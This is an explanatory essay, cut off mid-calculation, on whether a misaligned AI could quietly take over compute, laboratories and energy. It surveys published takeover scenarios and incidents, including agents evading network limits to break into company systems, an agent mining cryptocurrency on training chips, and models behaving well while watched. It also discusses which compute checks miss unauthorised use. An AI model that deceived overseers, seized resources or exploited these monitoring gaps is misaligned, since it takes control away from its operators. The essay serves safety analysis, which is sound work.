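# Could a misaligned AI quietly take control of laboratories, computing power and energy?

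## What the question asks

An AI takeover is a hypothetical situation in which AI systems decide what happens and people can no longer stop or overrule them. In a quiet takeover, the AI completes the decisive steps before the people who could stop it understand what is happening. In some accounts, those steps include gaining the use of data centres, laboratories, power supplies and factories. These resources already have owners and operators. An owner is a person, company or state with a legal and financial claim on a resource, whether or not they run it. An operator is the person or team that runs an AI system, laboratory, data centre or plant from day to day. Owners and operators are often different people who know different things about the same site. For example, a pension fund can own part of a power station without anyone at the fund knowing what happened in the control room last night.

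Official documents mostly use a related term, loss of control, but they differ on how severe a situation must be to count. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, applies the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it only when systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI that ran outside human control for two weeks before its operator shut it down could meet the panel's definition during that time, but it would not meet the Safety Report's and would be far from a takeover.

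### Misalignment and the use of resources

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or conscious. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they wanted, or the system may learn the wrong goal from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin from one fixed spot and kept going to that spot after researchers moved the coin. Whatever a system's goal, money, computing power and freedom from interference usually make it easier to reach. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example that even a system that only calculates digits of pi would have a reason to acquire physical resources, because they would let it calculate more digits. Staying switched on helps in the same way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes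 the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." This pattern, in which very different final goals call for many of the same means, is usually called instrumental convergence.

Even if resources would help an AI, it may not go after them. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats power as useful almost by definition, and so expects misaligned systems capable of strategic planning to seek it by default. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges this kind of inference. It distinguishes the claim that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals from the claim that AI agents will pursue those means, and objects that many writers assume or argue that the first implies the second. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least some truth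 in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options would give it more power.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument that an AI would try to take control of data centres and power stations is therefore stronger if the AI has a realistic way to get and hold them. One can still study whether an AI could take control without having settled whether it would try.

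### Why software needs physical things

An AI model can act only while it is running on a computer. The chips, memory and networks that developers use to train and run AI systems are usually called compute. With more compute, more copies of a model can work at once, or each copy can work for longer. Compute also requires a building to house the chips and a steady supply of electricity.

AI systems now do much of their computing work as agents, which means they carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. An agent can write a program or place an order, but it cannot carry a box upstairs. It also needs a laboratory to find out whether a new material will crack, because it cannot work that out by reasoning alone. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what would happen if AI took over most research, predicts that abundant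 AI labour would greatly speed up mathematics and computer science but do much less for fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Software can use some laboratories more easily than others. In an automated laboratory, machines carry out most steps of an experiment under software control. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that outside customers direct over the internet.

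An AI that took control of these resources would also need to keep them running. In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, who works on whether AI systems could take over the world, wrote that AI systems without human help would have to operate robots to maintain the power infrastructure and the buildings around their chips just to avoid powering down. To grow, they would eventually have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres with new power sources. Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to maintain and replace their own power, chips and machines without human labour. Cotra's test is whether the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks they clearly could not at the start of 2026, might be able to within five years, and more likely than not will be able to within ten.

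A takeover does not require self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly hold robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. That dependence would limit how an AI could treat those people. An AI that needed human engineers to keep the grid running could not risk losing them, and they would keep some bargaining power as long as it needed them.

### Three routes to control

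An AI can gain control of a resource by taking it without permission, and something like this has already happened on a small scale. From May to July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around limits on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps.

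It can also buy or rent the resource under false pretences. The supplier provides servers or laboratory time as usual, but is wrong about who the customer is or what the customer is doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" among the capabilities that bear on loss of control. An AI that could earn these resources would have less need to seize them.

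People can also put the AI in charge openly, because it does the job well or cheaply. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI has its agents do research, and that they produce more than three days of output for every day of human work. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, think organisations generally lose control this way, giving it away one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to refuse. Researchers make a related distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI undermines oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight.

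"Quiet" describes the first two routes, theft and false pretences. Both depend on the owner or operator not knowing the truth, and both tend to end when somebody finds out. Open delegation is not quiet in this sense, because the owner knows that an AI is running the plant. But the owner may not know that the AI is misaligned, so a quiet takeover can still start from open delegation. There is some reason to expect misalignment to stay hidden. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that developers who penalise the power-seeking they observe could inadvertently reward power-seeking that is harder to notice.

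*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys the concepts in this area, contrasts an overt, quick takeover with a gradual build-up of threats and vulnerabilities that ends when a trigger tips the balance. A hidden takeover could be quick or gradual.

The routes are harder to tell apart in an actual incident than in theory. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated the OpenAI case primarily as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. The two sides seem to differ partly in emphasis, and both explanations can be true of the same event. The panel itself says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practice was neglected, and adds that current training methods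 can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. If anything, the corporate explanation gives more reason for hope about takeover, because companies already know how to fix poor security, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment.

### From foothold to point of no return

If an AI has a few servers it should not have, that is a security incident. Four things have to happen before it becomes a takeover.

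1. The AI obtains a foothold: some resource that it can use for its own ends without its operator's knowledge.
2. It enlarges the foothold into more compute, more money, more copies of itself or wider access.
3. It turns these into power in the world, meaning the ability to get its way against people who do not cooperate.
4. It passes the point of no return, the stage after which noticing no longer helps, because the AI can withstand attempts to stop it.

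Evidence about the first step is of little use in judging the last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents operating on their own without anyone's knowledge or approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In the terms used above, a foothold was plausible but the point of no return was out of reach. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, so the finding applies only to the agents in use at the time. METR had unusually good access, but any of the four companies could have silently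 withdrawn partway through.

A plan with four necessary steps fails if any one of them fails, which is the main reason for examining the steps separately. But multiplying four small probabilities together is not enough to estimate the chance of success. The steps are correlated, since an AI good enough to manage the second is more likely to manage the third. A failed attempt at a foothold may also set an AI back very little if other copies can try again. And an AI that people have openly put in charge of a data centre has much of the second step done already.

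The last step may not be visible from outside. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date to worry about is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, and that this might come years before superhuman AI is in use. Kokotajlo's version is broader than the one in the list, since people could lose that ability through politics or bad timing, without any AI resisting them. In both versions, the outcome can be settled before everyone can see it.

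### A race between the AI and the response

Whether people can stop the AI before it takes control depends on two periods. Time to notice runs from the first unauthorised act until someone able to respond understands that something is wrong. Time to stop runs from that point until the activity stops. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly separates detection from response, and divides response into containing the system and neutralising the threat.

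A quiet takeover succeeds if the AI reaches the point of no return before its operators can notice and stop it. Suppose this takes the AI 100 days from its first unauthorised act, and the operators need 20 days to shut everything down. They will stop the AI if they understand the problem on day 60, but will be too late if they understand it on day 90, even though that is before the point of no return. Anyone who rejects the claim because "someone would notice" therefore also has to show that they would notice early enough to stop the AI.

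Noticing also includes understanding what has been seen. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By the definition above, the time to notice runs to July. They also argue that technical control, the ability to halt a system, protects nobody unless some identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it. The time to stop therefore includes the time spent deciding, such as a week of meetings about whether to halt a profitable system.

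If people openly give an AI computing power and permissions, it may commit no unauthorised act for months, and a monitor would have nothing to find. The AI could be most of the way to taking control before the period called "time to notice" begins.

The usual worry about speed is that AI will accelerate and people will not. Forethought illustrates this by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925, so that the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Forethought expects good decisions to remain limited by the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions. But an AI would face delays too, mostly from physical work such as building chip factories, which takes much longer than copying software. How much these delays would reduce the AI's speed advantage depends on how much of the chain it could complete with existing equipment.

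### The dishonest employee

A familiar and roughly similar case is the employee who misuses a company's money. A bookkeeper pays one false invoice, finds that nobody objects, and pays larger ones. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 such frauds in 143 countries and territories. The typical case lasted 12 months before detection. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary of the same data by the accounting firm Porte Brown, gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that ran longer than five years. The data include only frauds that somebody caught and investigated, so the true time to notice is presumably longer. If an AI could misuse a company's servers as inconspicuously, it could go unnoticed for a year, which would be a long head start.

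The comparison with a dishonest employee fails in several ways, some of which make an AI more dangerous and some less. Companies catch dishonest employees largely through other people. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE study, and 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag. An AI agent has no office colleagues to notice odd behaviour. However, its operator can record everything it does on the company's systems, which no employer can do with a bookkeeper. Frauds with three or more perpetrators caused a median loss of $324,000, against $55,000 for a person acting alone, and an AI that can copy itself would not have to recruit accomplices.

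The biggest difference is what happens after discovery. A company that uncovers a fraud a year late can still dismiss the employee and call the police, and the victims in the study referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. The bookkeeper may keep some of the money but never becomes able to resist dismissal or arrest. A misaligned AI past the point of no return could resist the equivalent measures, so the fraud figures are some evidence of how long people take to notice but very little evidence of whether they could still act once they had.

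## How a hidden takeover is supposed to happen

Six accounts of AI takeover, published between 2008 and November 2026, cover a wide range of the ways an AI could go from running on a computer to controlling the physical world. They differ in which resources the AI takes, what it has to hide and how capable it has to be, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

### The mail-order laboratory

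Eliezer Yudkowsky published the oldest of the six stories in 2008. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, in which MIRI asked the public for more such stories, quotes his story as a classic. In the story, an AI with only an internet connection solves a scientific problem that people have been unable to solve, and uses the solution to design something new. It sends the designs to commercial laboratories that make samples to order, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround. It pays, blackmails or fools one person into receiving the parcels and combining their contents. The result is a crude tool, which the AI uses to build a better one, and so on until it has technology far beyond anything people have.

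The AI uses only a few days of laboratory time and one person's physical help. The laboratories know about the order and the helper knows about the parcels, but the AI must keep both from learning the purpose. The rest of the plan is the AI's own thinking, which stays hidden without any effort. The AI needs secrecy only until the new technology works. If that took a week, people would have to notice and stop the AI within that week, and the first visible sign would be an ordinary commercial order.

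The story assumes an AI so good at science that its designs work with almost no trial and error. That is a lot to assume, and whether laboratory work can go that fast is a separate question. The story also assumes that nobody else has a similar AI. One reader of MIRI's post mocked this assumption by moving the story to 1920. In that version, an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone, no human with a slide rule can compete, and it ends up doing the sums for every big company and taking over the world. Companies in the 1920s actually bought their own calculating machines. If AI makes a new kind of design possible, other people will probably be able to use it too, including people working on defences. This objection is weaker if one AI is far ahead of all the others.

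MIRI asked for takeover routes that did not rely on a scientific breakthrough and used only technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years.

### Winning by number

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

Karnofsky's estimate rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Taking figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposed that the first AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036. Training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing that went into training would therefore be enough to run copies for

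10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds in total.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky put that at more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But the argument can hold despite a fairly large error. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be 30 million of them. A reader also objected that a developer that had spent nearly all its money on training might not be able to afford to run anything. One reply was that a developer that had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked.

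Karnofsky argued that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compared them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison works well for money and persuasion but less well for survival, because nobody on Earth could switch off the people on the other planet, whereas AIs run on machines that people own.

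Karnofsky accepted that the threat of being unplugged would make a takeover harder for the AIs, so property is central to this scenario. The AIs need somewhere to run that people will not shut down, which Karnofsky calls a headquarters. Human allies could rent or buy it for them, so that on paper it belongs to a person. Or the AIs could stay on a company's servers and pretend to do the company's work. Either way, they have to hide who is using the machines, probably for much longer than in the mail-order story, because the headquarters has to earn money and expand before it can withstand an attack.

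Karnofsky thinks running fewer AIs would not remove the danger, because most of the world's computers would then be available for a single escaped AI to rent.

The scenario also depends on large numbers of AIs acting together. A reader objected that even a small difference in goals might break up such an alliance. The reply was that nobody knows, but that AIs made by very similar methods have a reasonable chance of having similar goals. Karnofsky expected some warning signs before an uprising but doubted that they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people start fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. Another reader pointed out that a civil war divides people between competing interests, while nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to resist it. That seems right, but people have to agree on what is happening before they can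 act on their common interest.

### Good behaviour until it pays to stop

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, also from 2022, explains how training could produce an AI that behaves well until it can take control. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult tasks and rewards it for results that score well with human judges and on other measures. Alex becomes good at planning and learns how Magma trains it. Because the judges make mistakes, Alex can sometimes earn a higher reward by misleading them than by doing what they want. While Magma is in control, Alex's best strategy is to appear safe at all times and to mislead people only when doing so earns more reward.

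Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, and they produce decades' worth of innovation in months. People can still see whether things appear to be going well, but they understand less and less of what the copies do. Eventually, whether the copies want high rewards or something else, they can get more of it by seizing control than by pleasing the people who judge their work.

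Alex does not have to steal anything before the takeover itself, because Magma gives it the computing power, the internet access and the research programme. It only has to hide why it behaves well. Even a failed takeover attempt might not help Magma much, because if the company responded with a large negative reward, Alex might learn to be more patient, which would make later warning signs harder to see.

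Cotra concluded that a takeover was more likely than not if three assumptions held: companies train the most powerful models they can without pausing, this way of training keeps working until models can do frontier research on their own, and companies take only the most basic precautions against takeover. She adopted the first and third assumptions as a starting point for discussion, without claiming that they were true, and described her scenario as faster and simpler than the future she thought most likely. Her estimate therefore depends on these assumptions and should not be quoted as her forecast.

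The weakest assumption may be that punishment would teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, discussed a model that gets a low reward for breaking a server in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He thought it very unclear whether the model would learn to leave servers alone or to make sure that nobody finds out.

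Christiano also expected that, if these problems are real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence in advance. But he thought it fairly likely that people would not see offences grow steadily from small to large, because for a model that understands its situation, a half-measure that people will detect is a mistake. Laboratory experiments may therefore give better warning than the record of real incidents, but test results may be unreliable too. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is part of what Alex does, but it doesn't show that any current system is waiting for a chance to take over.

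### An economy handed over

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows the handover further, into factories and government. It begins in 2025, when AI agents are impressive but unreliable and a fictional company, OpenBrain, is building the biggest data centres ever. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research until they are far better at it than people are. In the worse of the story's two endings, researchers find inconclusive evidence that the latest model is misaligned, and OpenBrain's leaders are afraid of losing their lead over China, so they keep using it. Governments let AIs build and run a new industrial economy of robots and factories in special zones. In 2030 the AIs, which no longer need people and find them in the way, kill almost everyone.

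Very little of this happens in secret in *AI 2027*. The factories are in plain view, and the people in charge want more of them. The AIs have to conceal their goals, and they partly fail. Some people notice in time, though others decide to carry on. The AIs are enormously capable by the end, but OpenBrain and the US government know they are building something superhuman. A critic would therefore have to argue that people who had seen inconclusive signs of misalignment would give up the profits and the military advantage, rather than just that somebody would notice the robots.

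The dates have moved since publication. A month later, in Ross Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), Kokotajlo guessed 2028 instead of 2027. By September 2025 he was arguing that AI as generally capable as a person could arrive by 2029. His estimate then moved earlier. In November 2026 he debated Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, and Patel (2026) reported both forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AIs improve AI so quickly that they soon surpass every human expert. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, in 2027. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

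A forecast that slips by a year or two and then returns to its original date is a poor guide to timing. The handover could happen on either timetable, but on Erdil's, people would have many more years to learn how these systems behave before depending on them.

### Borrowing human industry

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, also of MIRI, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page of the book's online supplement, responds to the view that an AI would first have to build its own economy. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it could use human infrastructure until it developed something better. It could run on existing computers and take control of industrial machines. Existing robots could build more efficient robot factories, and existing laboratories could make the AI's biotechnology, until it was completely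 self-sufficient. They argue that a superintelligence would start with the industry that humans had to build from nothing.

A hidden takeover would be easier for the AI than the mail-order story in one way, because the AI would not have to get from an email to a new technology in a few steps. But it would have more to hide, because a commercial laboratory expects unfamiliar orders, while a factory owner would wonder why the robots were building something nobody had ordered. The AI would need a false explanation that satisfied the owner, or enough power that the owner's objections no longer mattered.

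Yudkowsky and Soares also assume a superintelligence, not just many human-level AIs. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the danger that both men helped to write, gives reasons to expect AI to pass human level quickly. One of its examples is the board game Go, where computers went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is a favourable example, however, because it has exact rules and a program can easily play millions of practice games. Nobody can practise running a chip factory that way.

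The supplement estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at a time in August 2025. The number in Karnofsky's calculation is about 1,500 times larger, and a copy of GPT-5 could not do everything a skilled person does at a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on such comparisons, because they don't expect one copy of an AI to be much like one person. But they think that once there was an AI that could take over with a million copies, a million copies of it would soon exist.

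A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, pointed to the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. Like the book's AI, those agents used people's computers for purposes no human had given them. But several of their groups formed, ended and formed again within a few months, which falls far short of keeping control of a data centre, let alone running a factory.

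### From one company to the internet

Christiano described the most recent of the six scenarios on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 16 November 2026, and the mathematician Olle Häggström summarised it the next day in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026). In this scenario, AIs take over more and more of the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up sharply. A swarm of rogue agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of superhuman copies take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and then overthrow the US government. Häggström likened the first stage to the Hugging Face incident "on steroids".

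In this summary, the swarm takes control of the company's compute first and then everyone else's. The takeover does not involve laboratories or factories until people have already lost. The swarm has to hide its control of the company from the staff, at least until enough copies are running outside it. It could hardly hide billions of copies, so from then on it would depend on acting faster than people could respond. Gibbs also reports Christiano's view that an AI could recruit human allies, turn people with conflicting goals against each other, and create confusion about who was responsible.

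Christiano gave several probabilities of takeover that month, which are easy to confuse because they cover different periods and conditions. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported the estimate from the Toronto lectures, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published the others.

| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as rapidly as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
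| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow | Perhaps one in three |

Christiano used "takeover" to mean that people could no more stop the AIs than a private citizen could stop the US military. If only a superintelligent AI could manage this within a year, the third estimate could be no higher than the one-in-three figure, so it would lie between 10% and 33%.

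Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted that Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but spoke as a private citizen. One thing that changed Christiano's view was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. In an earlier interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Christiano had put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observed that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. The recent results are good evidence that AI could soon do AI research extremely well, but much weaker evidence about the later stages, in which the swarm has to beat a company's staff and then a government.

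### Hidden leaps and willing handovers

Both of Yudkowsky's scenarios end with the AI developing technology that nobody else has, before anyone can stop it. Christiano's 2026 scenario also depends on a leap, but in AI research, at a company that is trying to make it happen and fails to see who controls the result.

In Cotra's story and *AI 2027*, a takeover requires little more than people continuing to hand control to AIs. Christiano described such a world in the 2023 talk, and at the time called it the single most likely route to catastrophe. In that world, AIs run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs before anything bad happens. In Karnofsky's argument, people willingly create the huge population of AIs, but the AIs still have to get their headquarters by theft or deception.

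Physical delay is a serious problem for the scenarios that need new technology. If an invention takes five years of failed experiments, the AI has to stay hidden or unbeatable for that long. Delay matters much less after a handover, because the owners are paying for the experiments and want them to succeed. Similarly, the 1920 parody counts against scenarios in which an AI keeps a new technology to itself, but hardly at all against those in which people have put an AI in charge of technology they all know about.

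The objection that someone would notice is strongest when the AI relies on theft and disguise, as in Karnofsky's headquarters and the first stage of Christiano's 2026 scenario. If people hand control to the AI, there may be no unauthorised act to find. An inspector would have to discover the AI's goals, and if AIs did most of the monitoring, the inspector would have to rely on other AIs to do it.

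In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) questions the last stage. Steckler considers escaped agents a serious concern but doubts that they foreshadow a rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force, because seizing that kind of power is much harder than many people suggest. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which an AI that starts with only computers has to defeat an army. But in the version Steckler quotes from Cotra, written after the Hugging Face incident, a rogue swarm gains full control of an AI company as people hand work to it. By then, governments and militaries may depend entirely on the company's systems, so the swarm would have much less to seize. The strength of Steckler's objection therefore depends on how much armed forces delegate to AI and whether they can still operate without it.

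Some objections apply mainly to handovers. A reader of MIRI's request doubted that an AI chief executive would really control a company, since it could negotiate a merger but could not order the staff to make nerve gas. People who delegate a job usually set limits and keep the right to take it back. Christiano argued in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that this right could become worthless. Once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want the change reversed. The reader's objection is strong while people still do most of the work, but it weakens as they hand over more jobs.

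Doubts about whether AIs would cooperate matter more in a world with many different systems than in one with many copies of a single model, but doubts about motive apply to every scenario. According to Patel, one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and Erdil is how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem pretty nice. This supports Erdil's side, and it has been observed in a great many real interactions. But Cotra's Alex would also seem nice as long as people were in control, so good behaviour is weaker evidence about a model that understands its situation than about one that doesn't.

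Fewer of these objections apply to the handover scenarios than to the others, so the handover scenarios are harder to dismiss. People also have more chances to avoid a handover than a takeover that relies on an invention they have never heard of. A factory owner, for example, can decline to put an AI in charge, or can keep enough trained staff to run the plant without it.

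## Computing power

Every AI in these scenarios has to run on somebody's chips. Data centres share their chips among many users, so operators have to decide whose programs run and charge for them. The resulting records of who ran what are also the main way to find unauthorised programs.

### From request to bill

Suppose an AI agent starts a computing job that nobody asked for. It goes through much the same steps as any other job.

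To run the job, the agent first needs an account with a cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet and links each account to a name and a means of payment. The agent could open an account under a false name, steal one, or use one its operator gave it. The holder of a stolen account may notice activity they don't recognise, but an account from the operator is not suspicious in itself.

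Each account has a quota that limits how many chips it can use at once. New customers often get few or none of the best chips until they request more, and an employee or automated system reviews the request. A job that stays within the quota doesn't trigger this review.

Software called a scheduler then assigns the job to free machines. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training AI agents by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a system called ROCK that does this. ROCK checks each request, chooses the machines and sets up a sandbox, which is a closed-off workspace where an agent can run code. It can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, far too many for a person to approve each one. Schedulers normally record which account submitted each job. When chips are scarce, people whose jobs are waiting may also ask what is ahead of them in the queue.

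While the job runs, the operator can measure how busy the chips are and how much memory and power they use. These readings show little about the purpose of the work, and they vary widely even when nothing is wrong. In the kind of training that the Alibaba-affiliated team describes, many chips sit underused while a few slow tasks finish, then become busy again when the next batch starts.

The machines also log events such as sign-ins, programs starting and connections to other computers. These logs are the most detailed evidence, but nobody could read them all, so operators use security software to search them for suspicious patterns and alert staff.

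Finally, the cloud company multiplies the number of chips by the hours used and the hourly price, and bills the customer, often monthly. The bill arrives after the chips have been used, but a customer can object to a large bill without suspecting anything. Bills are less useful for noticing unauthorized use if a company owns its chips or rents them in bulk, because an extra job may then add nothing to the bill.

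These checks work best against a job that nobody approved. If an approved job does something unapproved, the account, quota and bill can all be in order, and the operator has to find the problem in the chip readings or the logs. *Let It Flow* reports a real case of this.

### A model that mined cryptocurrency

The team was training ROME, an open-source agent that writes software and uses other programs. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Early one morning the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which monitors network traffic, had reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and others were for traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do huge numbers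 of calculations to earn digital money.

The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a faulty network setting or a break-in from outside. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting these actions itself, although they were not part of any task or needed to complete one.

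The AI agent ROME used some of the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. According to *Let It Flow*, this diverted computing power from the training, raised costs and exposed its developers to legal and reputational risk. In another instance, ROME opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the developers' control over ROME.

The team describes changes to the model's training. It reviewed the logs of the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within the limits people had set, and behaviour that people could not trust or check. It then built a system that put hazards into otherwise ordinary tasks. In one example, changing a protected system file looks like a quick way to finish a coding job. The team also produced examples of agents completing such tasks safely, for later training.

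This is good evidence that a model can misuse computing power during ordinary training without anyone telling it to, but weaker evidence that ROME was seeking power. The team called the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, but did not report an experiment to isolate the cause. They also did not say where any money went, and mining does little for an agent unless it spends the proceeds. The account gives no dates or amounts, so readers cannot tell how long the team took to notice or how much ROME took.

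The firewall issued an alert because of network traffic, and security software is built to recognise the traffic that mining produces. If an agent had used the same chips for something that produced no unusual traffic, the team might have had to find it some other way.

### What it costs to run a copy

The computing power an AI would need depends on how many copies of itself it runs. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, provides most of the figures for a rough calculation. Output is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The calculation depends on six assumptions.

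1. The model is the size of Kimi K2.6, which was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. It has a trillion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and they take up 500 gigabytes (GB). Epoch AI knows little about the design of the closed frontier models, which could be larger.
2. It runs on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. A rack of 72 GB200s has 13,400 GB of memory, or 186 GB per chip.
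3. Each copy writes 35 tokens a second, day and night. For every 1,000 tokens that it writes, it reads 128,000, the heaviest pattern of agent work that Epoch AI considers.
4. The world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could together write 500 million tokens a second in this pattern.
5. One chip costs $150 a day to rent.
6. The world had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and this stock grows 2.6-fold during 2026.

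The rental price is the least certain of these. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose that year from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000, which gives $49 a day for each H100-equivalent. Prices had risen about 30% by May 2026, which would bring this to roughly $63. A GB200 or GB300 does the work of about 2.4 H100s, so it would cost about $150 a day to rent. The rent could easily be twice that. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s and part of another, though Epoch AI suspects that this included a large premium.

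For a single copy, the main requirement is memory:

500 GB ÷ 186 GB per chip = 2.7 chips.

Three chips would therefore hold the weights, and the table allows four to leave room for working memory. Many copies need far fewer chips each, because they can share one set of weights. The limit is then how fast the chips can write:

500 million tokens a second ÷ 3.4 million chips = 147 tokens a second per chip,

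147 ÷ 35 = 4.2 copies per chip.

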